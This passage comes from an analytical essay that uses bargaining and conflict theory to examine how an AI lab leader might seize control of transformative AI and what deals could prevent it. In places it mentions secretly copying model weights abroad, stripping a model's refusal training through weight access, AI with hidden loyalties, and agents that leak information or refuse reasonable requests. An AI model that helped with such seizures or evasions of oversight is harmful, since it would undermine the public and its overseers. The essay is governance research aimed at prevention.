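A leader who loses the draw gets nothing by accepting the result, but can still attempt a seizure worth 0.30. A government that loses can still fight for 0.45. Each side would therefore agree to the lottery and then break the agreement if it lost. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* makes the same point about two countries that draw lots for an indivisible holy site. The losing country has no reason to concede unless something binds it to the result.

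Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration. Two companies in a contract dispute may prefer an arbitrator to an expensive trial, but only if the loser can't go to court anyway. This is why he classes indivisibility as a commitment problem. But MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides from 2023, still lists indivisible goods as a separate cause of war, alongside uncertainty and shifting power.

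A consolation prize would make losing the draw easier to accept. Suppose a leader who loses keeps a tenth of the prize as private wealth but would forfeit it by fighting. The leader then accepts the result if a seizure has less than about a 13 percent chance of success, because 0.13 × 0.75 is roughly 0.10. Someone other than the leader would probably have to control the data centres during the draw to bring the chance down that far.

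The winner can also break an agreement to share control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a deal in which the United States and China each promise to share power if they develop superintelligence first. Both might sign out of caution, but once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share.

### Taking turns

If the two sides took turns controlling the AI, each would get a substantial share without risking everything on one draw. But the side that went first could use its turn to make its control permanent.

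Suppose the two sides alternate control every year, the prize yields 1 a year, and a benefit next year is worth 90 percent as much as one today. When the first holder's year ends, stepping down and regaining control every second year is worth about 4.74 to it. Refusing to leave means a fight. If the fight again destroys a quarter of the prize, refusing is worth 7.5 times the holder's chance of winning, so the holder refuses if that chance is above 63 percent.

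The leader's chance of winning was 40 percent before taking command, but a year in charge of the most powerful AI could raise it well above 63 percent, the threshold above which a side would be tempted to stay in command. The government starts at 60 percent, so even a slight increase would be enough. Neither side can safely let the other go first. Shorter turns don't help much, because even very short ones raise the threshold only to about 67 percent.

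Elected leaders regularly hand over power, partly because they would need other people's help to keep it. Taking turns in power would be much less safe if AI systems could replace those people.

### One AI with several owners

The parties could instead build an AI that serves them all. AI systems already act on behalf of several people or organisations, known as principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the organisation deploying the system, its operator and its user as principals, and notes that deciding whose interests take precedence is partly a question of governance.

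Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, ask what such an AI should do when its principals have different goals and beliefs. They look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those where no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that, when the principals share beliefs, such a policy gives each principal's goals a fixed weight and maximises the weighted total. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights no longer work when beliefs differ.

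In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but they can bet on it. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split. A robot that gives fixed weights to their utilities can't offer both of them an expected 27. With equal weights, for instance, it always cuts the cake in half.

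Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal AI must use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal. It must also multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs assigned to what the AI has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. After three independent predictions of this kind, all of which Alice gets right, her goals count 729 times as much as Bob's.

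The weights have to shift because each principal expects to win these bets. Before the AI starts work, both therefore prefer a policy that rewards correct predictions to one that keeps the weights fixed.

Critch and Russell hope that attractive terms for joint ownership will make countries less likely to race to build separate systems. We can apply the same result to a lab leader and a government. Suppose they start with equal weights, and each year the leader assigns twice as much probability as the government to what actually happens. After three years, the leader's goals have eight times the weight of the government's, or 89 percent of the total. This outcome is quite plausible, because a lab leader probably knows more than the government about what AI will soon be able to do. The government could lose most of its influence under an agreement it had considered fair.

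Critch doesn't recommend running an AI this way. In an interview with Filan (2020), he said that the result describes a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, because it rewards whoever had more accurate beliefs at the start. He worried that people with mistaken beliefs might sign up enthusiastically and be badly hurt, and he wanted the principals to share information first. The theorem assumes that they already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which would not hold if a leader were hiding the company's capabilities.

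Pareto-optimality also doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that always gives Alice the whole cake is Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped Bob would hurt her. The parties would still have to bargain over the weights, and the leader in our example would reject any worth less than 0.30. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Critch worked at the time, listed this among the open problems in *New paper* (2017), along with how to trade control for information and how to get principals to report their goals honestly.

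Later work has made some progress. Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), built a simple AI agent and observed it settling bets between its principals in this way. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) found that a principal may get more by misrepresenting its preferences to an AI that serves several people. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found a partial solution, which is to make people earn a large enough part of their rewards through their own work that the work they choose reveals what they really want. That may not help with transformative AI, which could do most of the work itself.

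Current AI models also have trouble representing one person while dealing with others. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 leading models in this role. Instructions and extra training made the models more loyal, but they still faced a trade-off between leaking information and refusing reasonable requests. Serving two rivals equally could be even harder than representing one person.

Even a perfectly impartial AI would not guarantee that a division of control lasts. Critch and Russell also require the principals to remain willing to uphold the contract after the AI has settled their bets. A principal who has lost most of its weight is much like the loser of Powell's lottery. If it can still seize the computers or retrain the system, it may prefer a fight to the little influence it has left.

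### Claims that rule out sharing

Some scholars think that people make a prize indivisible by the way they argue about it. The political scientist Stacie Goddard writes that "indivisible territory is a social construct" (quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond*, 2009). In her account, each side justifies its claim to win support, but some justifications leave it unable to accept that its opponent has any claim. Ron Hassner, who studies conflicts over holy places, argues that as a dispute drags on, people come to see the land as indivisible. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* draws on evolutionary and cognitive research on religion and offers a more optimistic view of settling such disputes.

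Something similar could happen with AI. A lab leader who says the lab deserves a return for building the technology can accept money, but one who says nobody else can be trusted with it has ruled out sharing it, and may find it hard to explain a compromise to staff who joined because they believed this. A government that describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction, as Ackerman does in calling for nationalisation, would struggle to justify leaving any of it in private hands.

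Describing AI as a winner-takes-all technology may have the same effect. MIRI quotes Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who argues that this description makes groups want to join the race and win. He would rather describe the race as reckless and likely to kill those who take part. If he is right, warning that the first company to build transformative AI will control everything could make that company's leaders less willing to share control.

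Powell agrees that states may bargain harder over some issues than others, but he doesn't think this explains war, because a lottery would still be better for both sides than fighting. His reply is weaker when people object to the lottery itself. Citizens who believe no private person should rule them are unlikely to accept a 40 percent chance of such rule, even if a fight carries the same risk.

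### A leader who wants sole control

Some leaders might value being in charge for its own sake, which would make money and offices poor substitutes. Damage to the economy might not bother them either. If such a leader ignores the damage completely, a fight with a 40 percent chance of success is worth 0.40 to them instead of 0.30. The other side still cares about the damage and would concede up to 0.55. Both would therefore prefer a lottery that gave the leader a 40 to 55 percent chance of sole control, but no democracy is likely to offer one. The other side's remaining option is to make a seizure less likely to succeed.

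A leader might instead want sole control only to stop someone else from having it. That aim is easier to satisfy, because it only requires an arrangement in which nobody has final command. Joint approval, which favours inaction, might suit such a leader well.

A leader who wants to rule may be hard to tell apart from one acting in self-defence, since both have a strong incentive to claim self-defence. Offering joint approval would provide some evidence, because a leader who refused it even when the safeguards bound the government just as tightly would be harder to believe.

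## What could hold the parties to an agreement?

Joint approval, like every other deal considered so far, lasts only while breaking it would be worse for the parties than keeping it. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) counts a division of money or jobs as shared power only if it also makes breaking the deal harmful to the ruler. Saudi Arabia, for example, gives its citizens lucrative public-sector jobs in return for staying out of politics. This buys their support but doesn't share power, because it gives them no way to stop the ruler from taking the jobs away.

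The weaker side can punish a breach if it has force of its own, which it could also use to attack, as in Paine's model. Institutions such as courts and legislatures can also enforce an agreement, but Meng and colleagues see a catch-22 in relying on them. A ruler can easily ignore a weak institution, so a promise to obey it isn't credible. If the institution is strong, a small concession can snowball until the ruler has given away far more than intended, and a ruler who foresees this may refuse to make the concession. A lab leader might reject even a modest oversight body for that reason.

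### Courts and corporate charters

A court can freeze accounts, award damages and order a company to hand over documents. It can also rule against the government, which helps a lab leader who fears expropriation. But a court relies on police officers, bank clerks and data-centre operators to carry out its orders.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains such obedience with a simple example. Two peasants arrive at the same ripe field. If both claim the harvest, they fight and both lose, but if one gives way, the other gains and nobody gets hurt. Each therefore does best to follow a recognised ruler's decision, as long as each expects the other to follow it too. The ruler can settle the dispute without soldiers if the peasants share a belief about who is in charge.

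Courts plausibly depend on people expecting one another to obey rulings. A seizure succeeds when enough people start to expect everyone else to obey the leader instead. Judges could still rule against the leader after that, but nobody would carry out the ruling. Contracts and charters therefore restrain a leader much more effectively while the seizure could still fail than after it has succeeded.

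Courts would struggle to enforce some of these deals even in normal times. Forethought points out that a neutral third party can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet, and that most common-law courts won't let people sign away income from a contract that hasn't been made yet. Courts can also release someone from an agreement signed under duress, so a government that promised money to prevent a threatened seizure might have a good legal argument for not paying.

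A charter can restrain a leader from inside the company if someone else can enforce it and the leader can't change it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that in early October 2026 the trust could fill four of the seven board seats. One of those four was vacant, so the six sitting directors could split evenly, and Amodei, as chief executive, would then break the tie. The agreement that governs the trust is not public.

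Later that month Anthropic filed to sell shares on the stock market. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the proposed structure gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters through one special share, while the trust elects most of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. In his reading, the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Outside investors add little restraint, since only one of the five classes of common stock is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

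This structure might stop a founder whom the staff oppose, but probably not founders and staff who agree with each other. It also has opposite effects in the bargaining model. Founders who can't easily lose their company have a larger and safer q, which gives them less reason to attempt a seizure, but the board would be less able to stop one who tried.

### Staff who can refuse

Myerson mainly asks why a ruler would reward supporters once they have won the ruler's battles. In his numerical example, an island yields 90 a year to whoever rules it, and future income loses 5 percent of its value for each year of delay. A challenger arrives about once every five years, and the ruler needs captains to fight back. With 30 captains on each side the battle is even, and each captain will fight only if promised 2.5 a year. The ruler therefore owes the captains 75 of the 90.

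- If the ruler keeps the promise, ruling is worth (90 − 75) ÷ (0.05 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 100. The 0.2 is the yearly rate of challenges, and the 0.5 is the chance of surviving one.
- If the ruler cheats the captains and keeps everything until the next challenger wins, ruling is worth 90 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2) = 360.
- If the captains can depose a cheat at once, cheating is worth nothing.

Captains won't enlist with a ruler whom nobody can depose, because they can foresee that the ruler would cheat them. Myerson concludes that a strong leader needs a council of supporters who can hear each other's complaints and depose the leader. In his example, a ruler facing 30 opposing captains can't credibly recruit anyone without such a council.

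A lab leader who planned a seizure would need engineers, security staff and probably some officials, and they would have the same reason to worry about what happens to them afterwards. They would also worry about whether enough others would join. In the example, fewer than seven captains would be foolish to fight even if the ruler promised them the island's whole income, because they would almost certainly lose. Early refusals at a company could matter a great deal, since each one makes joining less attractive to everyone else.

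The council protects its own members, not the public. Myerson notes that supporters may not care if their leader cheats outsiders. But they may punish a leader for breaking a constitution if they see the breach as a betrayal of themselves. They are more likely to see it that way if the leader kept promising to respect the constitution while recruiting them. A government could therefore ask a lab leader to include the terms of a deal in the company's promises to its employees.

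AI weakens this check. Myerson finds that a leader who can replace supporters freely has no reason to reward them, and AI systems that did the captains' work might need no reward at all. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would also face few challengers and so need little support. Human supporters can also misjudge a leader. Stalin and Ivan the Terrible turned on their own courtiers, and Myerson's explanation is that their early supporters failed to foresee it.

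Supporters must also be able to share what they know with each other. *Ruling the Ruling Coalition* (Luo and Rozenas, 2023) finds that leaders get few chances to gather more power when members of a cabinet or parliament have the same information. A ruler can create such chances by giving some members information that others lack, but risks losing everything. AI companies have good security reasons to limit who knows about a project, but those limits could also give leaders chances to gather more power.

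### Can power-sharing sustain itself?

Using institutions to explain why an agreement holds doesn't explain what keeps the institutions strong. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) therefore models a ruler and an opposition without institutions. The ruler divides an income of 1 in each period. In some periods the opposition can fight. In some of the others, the ruler can become stronger, up to a limit that depends on factors such as technology and geography.

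Power-sharing in this model means the ruler stops short of the ceiling. It lasts only if the ruler prefers peace at that lower level to growing stronger and then fighting. The opposition must also prefer fighting a ruler who exceeds that level to tolerating the breach, because otherwise its threat to fight is not credible. If the ruler starts out weak, the outcome depends on how high the ceiling is.

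| The most power the ruler could reach | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Very low | Peace, and the ruler takes the little extra power available |
| Low | Peace with shared power |
| Intermediate | Shared power or a fight, depending on what each side expects of the other |
| High | The ruler takes all the power available, and a fight follows |
| Very high | Peace, but the ruler ends up with almost all the power |

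A lab leader who controls a company's AI and can keep making it stronger resembles the ruler in Luo's work, and the government resembles the opposition. The comparison is loose because Luo wrote about authoritarian regimes, but it suggests that transformative AI could make power-sharing impossible by raising the limit on how powerful one side can become. Spreading chips and the strongest models among several independent owners would lower that limit, which may do more to make a deal hold than better wording would.

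Suspicion can cause a fight in the intermediate case. If the opposition thinks the ruler wants everything, it will fight at the first chance, and a ruler who expects this should grab as much power as possible beforehand. Talking can clear up the suspicion, but it also lets a ruler who has overstepped a strict limit propose a looser one, which the opposition will accept because the alternative is a fight.

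### Using AI to enforce a deal

Forethought considers several ways AI could help the United States and China keep a resource-sharing deal.

Under *balanced growth*, both sides grow in power proportionally, and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, both care about the future, and no single breach can be decisive. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons worked roughly like this, with satellites and inspections to catch cheating.

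The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose a deal gives a lab leader 0.4 of a prize that yields 1 a year, and benefits next year are worth 90 percent as much as benefits today. Secretly using extra chips would gain the leader 0.1 once, and the government would respond by permanently cutting the leader's share by 0.05 a year. That cut is equivalent to losing 0.45 today, which is more than the gain, so the leader complies. But if the extra chips might also give the leader permanent control of the whole prize from next year, the leader does better by cheating once the chance of that exceeds about 6 percent. Taking away the leader's whole share would raise the threshold to about 39 percent, though such a harsh response to a small breach could start a fight.

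*Staged renegotiation.* The parties could agree on terms for, say, 20 years and negotiate again near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. A short deal is easier to sign, but whoever is stronger at the end will get better terms. Each side therefore has a reason to race to get stronger before the deadline, and the original deal may collapse.

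*Self-commitment.* A party could give AI systems the authority to punish any breach, including its own. Suppose a deal gives the leader half the prize, but the leader's chance of winning a fight later rises to 90 percent. If a fight destroys a tenth of the prize, seizing control is worth an average of 0.81 of the prize to the leader. If an AI system would then destroy 40 percent of whatever the leader won, that value falls to 0.49, slightly less than the deal provides. In Powell's condition, such a system raises d, so a deal can survive a larger shift in power. The other side still has to verify that the system will work as its owner claims, which may be no easier than watching for cheating directly.

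*A jointly built enforcer.* The United States and China could jointly build an impartial, AI-controlled military to enforce their deal. In the past, any enforcer strong enough would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture, but Forethought hopes that a jointly designed AI could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. If the deal were between a lab leader and a government, the leader's company might be the only organisation able to build the enforcer, and the government would have to rule out that the AI had hidden loyalties to the leader.

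The parties could merge functions until neither can manage without the other, as European countries did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. A government and a lab might share data centres and security staff. A split would then destroy more value, but the side that ran the shared facilities day to day might be able to keep them.

Forethought is unsure whether any of these mechanisms would work between great powers, but is more hopeful than not. The mechanisms could support each other, but political leaders might find the most promising ones too strange to trust.

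### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to reassuring rivals who fear a country's AI, both of which also apply to a lab leader. A penalty that seems large to a country today may seem trivial once that country is vastly richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

For this reason, Patell and Guest doubt that sacrifices made in advance prove much. An aggressive country would willingly make them to look peaceful, since it has even more to gain than a peaceful country from being left alone until it is ready to strike. A penalty that falls only on a country that breaks its word is more convincing. Patell and Guest write about the US government, so the right-hand column of the table is an inference.

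| Mechanism | How it would restrain a country | How well it carries over to an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Voters and other countries punish a broken promise | Customers and staff can leave quickly, but they lose their leverage if a seizure succeeds |
| Rules written into AI systems | The AI refuses to help violate another country's sovereignty | Very directly, since the company writes the rules, but it can also rewrite them |
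| Escrow | A third party holds valuable assets and keeps them after a breach | Fairly well, if neither the company nor the government can take the assets back |
| Active shields | Weapons can fire only in response to an attack | Mainly to automated forces that the company supplies to a state |
| Automatic degradation | An attack triggers damage to the attacker's own key assets | Fairly well, if the leader can't disable the trigger |
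| Legislative approval | Congress must agree before a first strike | Partly, as outside approval for the most dangerous uses of a model |

Chips are promising for escrow because their owner could keep using them remotely while another jurisdiction held them. If the owner broke the deal, that jurisdiction could seize or destroy them. Holding the chips inside the United States would do little to reassure a lab leader who fears the US government, but holding them abroad might alarm the government.

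A more serious weakness of rules inside AI systems is that developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A lab leader is one of the few people who might have that access. Even a model that always refused to help with a seizure might help build a successor that would help. Patell and Guest consider making each system pass its restrictions on to the next, but this would be very hard and could make a bad rule permanent.

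They are more optimistic about cases where a rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would abuse one. Reassurance then only has to reduce the rival's fear enough that it would not attack. Most governments probably have similar doubts about lab leaders today, so modest measures could be more effective now than once a company could clearly seize control.

### Could trusted AI end the problem?

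A more ambitious hope is that AI will eventually prevent parties from breaking their agreements. If there is nearly always a deal that both rivals would prefer to fighting, they lack only an enforcer they both trust. The American states created one when they formed a federal government, but great powers have never had one. An AI in charge of weapons might follow agreed rules indefinitely, and might also examine each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. Leaders who already relied on AI to run their armies and economies might not find it a large step to let AI enforce their agreements. Once small agreements had worked, the parties could extend them until none had an independent means of fighting.

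An enforcer doesn't have to be perfect, only reliable enough that both sides prefer the deal to a fight. Perfection is out of reach because every check needs another check. Inspecting an AI's weights doesn't reveal for certain how it will behave, and either side could sabotage a jointly trained system. In the earlier example with p = 0.4 and d = 0.25, the midpoint deal gives the leader 0.425 and the other side 0.575. Suppose a side gets nothing if the enforcer fails to protect it. Both sides still prefer the deal if each puts its own chance of that below about 22 percent. If a fight would destroy only 5 percent of the prize, the limit falls to about 4 percent. The enforcer must therefore be most reliable when a fight would destroy little, which may be the situation that advanced AI creates.

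A bigger worry is that an enforcer may not be ready in time. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one technology for enforcing limits through AI hardware could take several years to develop. If Ajeya Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is even roughly right, a company could gain a decisive lead before the technology is ready, and its leader would then have little reason to submit to an enforcer. The other side, fearing this, could also act before an enforcer is in place.

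Even an enforcer that arrived in time would uphold whatever terms the parties had signed, and those terms would reflect their relative power at the time. Earlier bargains have weakened as rulers died and rivals grew stronger, but an AI enforcer might prevent this one from ever changing. If the AI systems answered personally to a president and a lab leader, a deal that excluded everyone else could become permanent.

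Forethought suggests safeguards for early deals between individuals, such as letting a future AI cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it, or capping the share of their future resources that people can sign away, perhaps at a tenth. Similar safeguards in a deal with a lab leader would make a bad bargain less disastrous. But any clause that reopens the terms also gives each side a reason to gain strength before the clause takes effect.

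### Commitments that clash

Better ways of making commitments can also cause fights. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who can make fully credible commitments and have no private information in Fearon's sense. They can still fail to agree, like the two sides with irrevocable demands in Baliga and Sjöström's survey. If Alice commits to taking half of a resource and Bob commits to taking 70 percent, each falls back on whatever it planned to do without a deal, which may be to fight.

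The same could happen to a lab leader and a government whose AI systems bind them to their demands. Suppose again that both would rather settle on any share for the leader between 0.30 and 0.55 than fight. If the leader has irrevocably demanded at least 0.50 and the government has irrevocably offered at most 0.35, they fight, even though both would have preferred either share to fighting.

Alice and Bob can avoid some clashes by making their commitments conditional. Alice might commit to demanding everything if she can prove that Bob would give in, and to accepting any share of at least half otherwise. But each has reasons to avoid learning what the other has committed to. If Bob expects Alice to see his commitment and adapt to it, he gains by committing early to a high demand. Alice can remove that incentive by refusing to look until she has made her own commitment. Bob can reason the same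 way, and then neither learns that their demands clash until both are committed.

DiGiovanni deliberately doesn't assume that the agents predict each other correctly, and suggests that they might keep their demands separate from a rule for renegotiating if those demands conflict. If the rule split the difference, each side would gain by demanding more at the start. A lab leader and a government could reduce the danger by agreeing on the rule before either installed a system that could not back down.

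## Does a theory about states fit one person inside a company?

The agreements discussed so far require two parties who know they are bargaining, weigh accepting a share against fighting, and can speak for everyone on their side. That roughly describes two governments in a crisis. It fits less well when one party is a lab leader with a secret plan and the other is the scattered group of people who would have to stop it.

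### A surprise leaves no time for an offer

A government can't make a deal to prevent a seizure it doesn't see coming. States have the same problem with the fait accompli, in which one side acts first and leaves the other to accept the result or fight to reverse it. *By fait accompli, not coercion*, by the political scientist Dan Altman, counts 112 times that states took territory this way between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 times that publicly declared threats made an opponent give up territory. The second count leaves out private threats and quiet deals, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, the record fits poorly with a theory in which two sides negotiate first and fight only if the talks fail.

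The tactic leaves the other side to decide whether to start a fight. *Salami Tactics* (2021) quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who wrote that "the former defender is now the potential challenger". A lab leader might secretly copy a model's weights to servers abroad, or train a model that the law forbids, and then inform the government. Officials would have to decide whether undoing this was worth a confrontation.

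In the model, a fait accompli is a final demand that the leader makes by acting. Baliga and Sjöström treat a first mover's ultimatum in the same way. In the earlier example, a seizure has a 40 percent chance of success and the bargaining range runs from 0.30 to 0.55. If the government made the final offer, it would offer the leader only 0.30, but it would tolerate any grab that left the leader with less than 0.55 rather than fight.

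The leader can't be sure that the government will give in. Suppose the leader could instead negotiate a share of 0.425, the midpoint of the range. Grabbing 0.55 is the better bet if the chance of a fight is below one half. If failure also brings a prison sentence as bad as losing a fifth of the prize, that chance must be below about one third. So a leader may prefer a grab even when a good deal is available.

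Such bets often go wrong. Baliga and Sjöström quote Blainey's observation that "plunderers" usually expected to take territory without a war, or at worst with a short, victorious one. Louis XIV in 1701 and Frederick the Great in 1740 both got long wars instead. The strategist Van Jackson (2016) points out in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* that Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 was also a fait accompli. President Nasser probably didn't mean to trigger the Israeli invasion that followed.

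Surprise probably falls under the commitment problem, which is already on Fearon's list of causes of conflict. Jackson reports that the political scientist Ahmer Tarar traces the military fait accompli to a commitment problem. The side that wants a change doesn't trust a warned defender to hold off on preparations that could defeat the move. A lab leader who opened talks would have the same worry. This is the disclosure problem combined with a first-strike advantage, which Powell also classes as a commitment problem. The combination is harder to solve than either part, because even a perfectly enforceable agreement might come too late. Baliga and Sjöström note that when striking first helps, war may be unavoidable if one side can attack before the two have signed a treaty.

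The government must therefore settle its terms before anyone makes a threat, and find a way to force a quiet grab into the open. Slides from the research firm NSI (2018) warn that a credible defence against open attack may not deter a fait accompli, and that clear declarations of policy are "no panacea". They recommend tripwires, such as the Western troops in Berlin, who could not have stopped a Soviet attack but whose presence meant that any attack would start a larger war. Evaluators inside a company could act as a similar tripwire, since a leader would have to expel or deceive them early on. The slides add that installing a tripwire can itself be provocative.

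The comparison with land grabs applies more to a leader who slips out of oversight step by step than to one who tries to take everything in a day. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) finds that states now tend to seize small regions and then try to avoid war, whereas before 1945 they often started wars to occupy large ones. Surprise makes step-by-step seizures noticeably more likely than the model implies, although many of them would never lead to a fight.

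### When other people bear the damage

Fearon set aside leaders who gain from a war while others bear the losses. He accepted that such leaders could be perfectly rational, and conceded that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate, if cumbersome, name for what he was studying. A lab leader might be such a case, keeping most of the gains from seizing control and suffering little of the damage.

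Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* models the leaders whom Fearon set aside. It defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader who would collect 30 percent of the gains and bear 10 percent of the losses has a bias of 3. In the paper's main example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. Fighting destroys a tenth of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of what the loser started with.

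- An unbiased leader expects to gain 20 and lose 30, so prefers peace and would pay up to 10 to keep it.
- A leader with a bias of 3 counts the gain as 60 against a loss of 30, and wants war. A payment of 10 counts as 30, which is just enough to prevent it.
- A leader with a bias of 4 would need 12.5, more than an unbiased opponent will pay, so there is a war.
- If both leaders have a bias of 3, both want war and no payment can stop it.

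So even though both sides know the odds and would keep their promises, the bargaining range can close because nobody in the negotiation gives full weight to the losses of the biased leader's citizens.

That condition may not hold for a lab leader. If a seizure harms the public, the government has reason to count that harm as its own loss. The next table keeps the chance of success at 40 percent and the total damage at a quarter of the prize, and changes only who bears the damage.

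| Who bears the damage | Least the leader accepts | Most the other side concedes | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever wins the prize, as in Powell's model | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| The other side bears all of it | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| The other side bears 0.15, and people whom neither side represents bear 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| People whom neither side represents bear all of it | 0.40 | 0.40 | None |

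A leader who escapes the damage demands more, but the bargaining range stays the same width if the other side bears the damage instead. The range shrinks when the losses fall on people outside the negotiation, who might include foreigners, future generations or the company's own shareholders. It can also close if ruling brings the leader a private satisfaction that no deal could provide. In the second row, that satisfaction would have to be worth more than about 62 percent of the whole prize.

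Bias can also make a leader more cautious. Jackson and Morelli mention politicians who fear losing office after a defeat and therefore give losses extra weight. A lab leader who tries to seize control and fails could lose a fortune and go to prison, while the staff find other jobs. For most company heads today, that personal risk probably outweighs the advantage of having others bear the damage.

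Another reply to the worry about bias is that if a war harms a country overall, the people it would harm could pay the people who want it to accept peace, leaving both groups better off. Davis (2021), in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, argues that political influence therefore matters less when it is cheap to move money between groups. In this model, a government could care a hundred times more about the beneficiaries of war than about its victims and still choose peace, because peace provides a larger total, which the government could divide as it liked. War becomes possible only when such payments are wasteful. Davis compares these payments to a leaky bucket and counts political embarrassment and the burden of enforcement among the leaks.

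We can apply the leaky bucket to the second row of the table. The leader holds 0.05 now and must end up with at least 0.40, a gain of 0.35. The others hold 0.95 and expect 0.35 from a fight, so they would give up as much as 0.60. A deal can work if no more than about 42 percent of what they give up is lost in the transfer. An unpopular settlement that led to years of lawsuits might well lose that much. On the other hand, a veto that the leader prizes and the government hardly notices would give the leader more than it takes from the government.

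Davis notes that a head of government who is about to lose office may gamble on war to keep it, because nobody has a reason to pay the promised compensation once the leader is gone. A chief executive can at least get severance pay written into a contract, but one who expected an investigation after leaving would also need a promise of leniency from prosecutors, which is much less secure.

A long quiet period also wouldn't prove that a biased leader is safe. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends Jackson and Morelli's model from one round to many, with a leader who stays in power for a long time, and finds that war sometimes comes only after a substantial delay. Founders whom nobody can easily remove resemble that leader more than an ordinary chief executive does.

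### Who could make an offer and keep it?

So far, "the other side" has meant the state, the board, the staff, rival companies and the public together. None of them can speak for the rest, and each controls only part of what a leader might want.

| Party | What it could offer | What it can't promise |
|---|---|---|
| President or prime minister | Contracts, appointments, restraint by government agencies | That courts, legislators and successors will go along |
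| Legislature | Laws on ownership, compensation and oversight | That a later legislature won't repeal them |
| Board | Pay and a secure position in the company | Protection from the state |
| Staff | Continued work and support | That every employee will comply |
| Rival companies | Licences or shared computing capacity | That other rivals won't race ahead |

Suppose a deal would give the leader 0.425 if every other party keeps its word, and nothing if any of them breaks it. Each party independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word. With one such party, the deal is worth about 0.38 to the leader. With four, it is worth about 0.28, less than the 0.30 expected from a seizure, so the leader would reject the deal even though each party is fairly trustworthy.

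Foreign governments add to the difficulty. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post that refers to an Anthropic model in its title, predicts that states will increasingly treat access to leading AI systems as a question of sovereignty. It argues that a country that needs an American company's systems to defend its own networks isn't fully sovereign. A bargain between Washington and a lab leader could give such a country a strong reason to interfere.

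The best reply is that insiders do bargain with divided governments. The closest precedent is in *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013), which studies dictators who need the army to put down mass opposition. The army uses that dependence to demand more autonomy and a say in policy, and threatens to intervene if civilian leaders break the resulting compromise. Svolik finds that intervention is most likely when the threat from the population is moderate. By analogy, a government that came to depend on one lab for its defence might face similar demands, and the danger of intervention might be greatest when the dependence was substantial but not complete. The analogy is limited because lab leaders today, unlike generals, don't command troops.

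In a democracy, the most believable offer would probably combine a law with matching changes to the company's charter, since no single official could deliver both. Both take time and publicity, so such an offer suits a settlement made well in advance much better than one made in a crisis.

A divided opponent is harder to make a deal with, but also harder to defeat. A president who gave in could not surrender on behalf of the courts, the staff or other countries, so the leader would have to overcome each of them.

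The leader's side is divided too. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, points out that people trying to concentrate power need supporters, who have ethical standards of their own and have to be given plausible justifications. Until AI can replace those supporters, the need for them makes a seizure less likely than a model with one person on each side implies.

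Subordinates can also start conflicts their leader didn't plan. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that attempts to seize small areas since 1945 often grew out of career incentives within armies, and that people often seized territory "to be seen seizing it". An ambitious project head might take a forbidden step to impress colleagues, and a deal with the chief executive might not prevent that.

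### Leaders who don't compare shares

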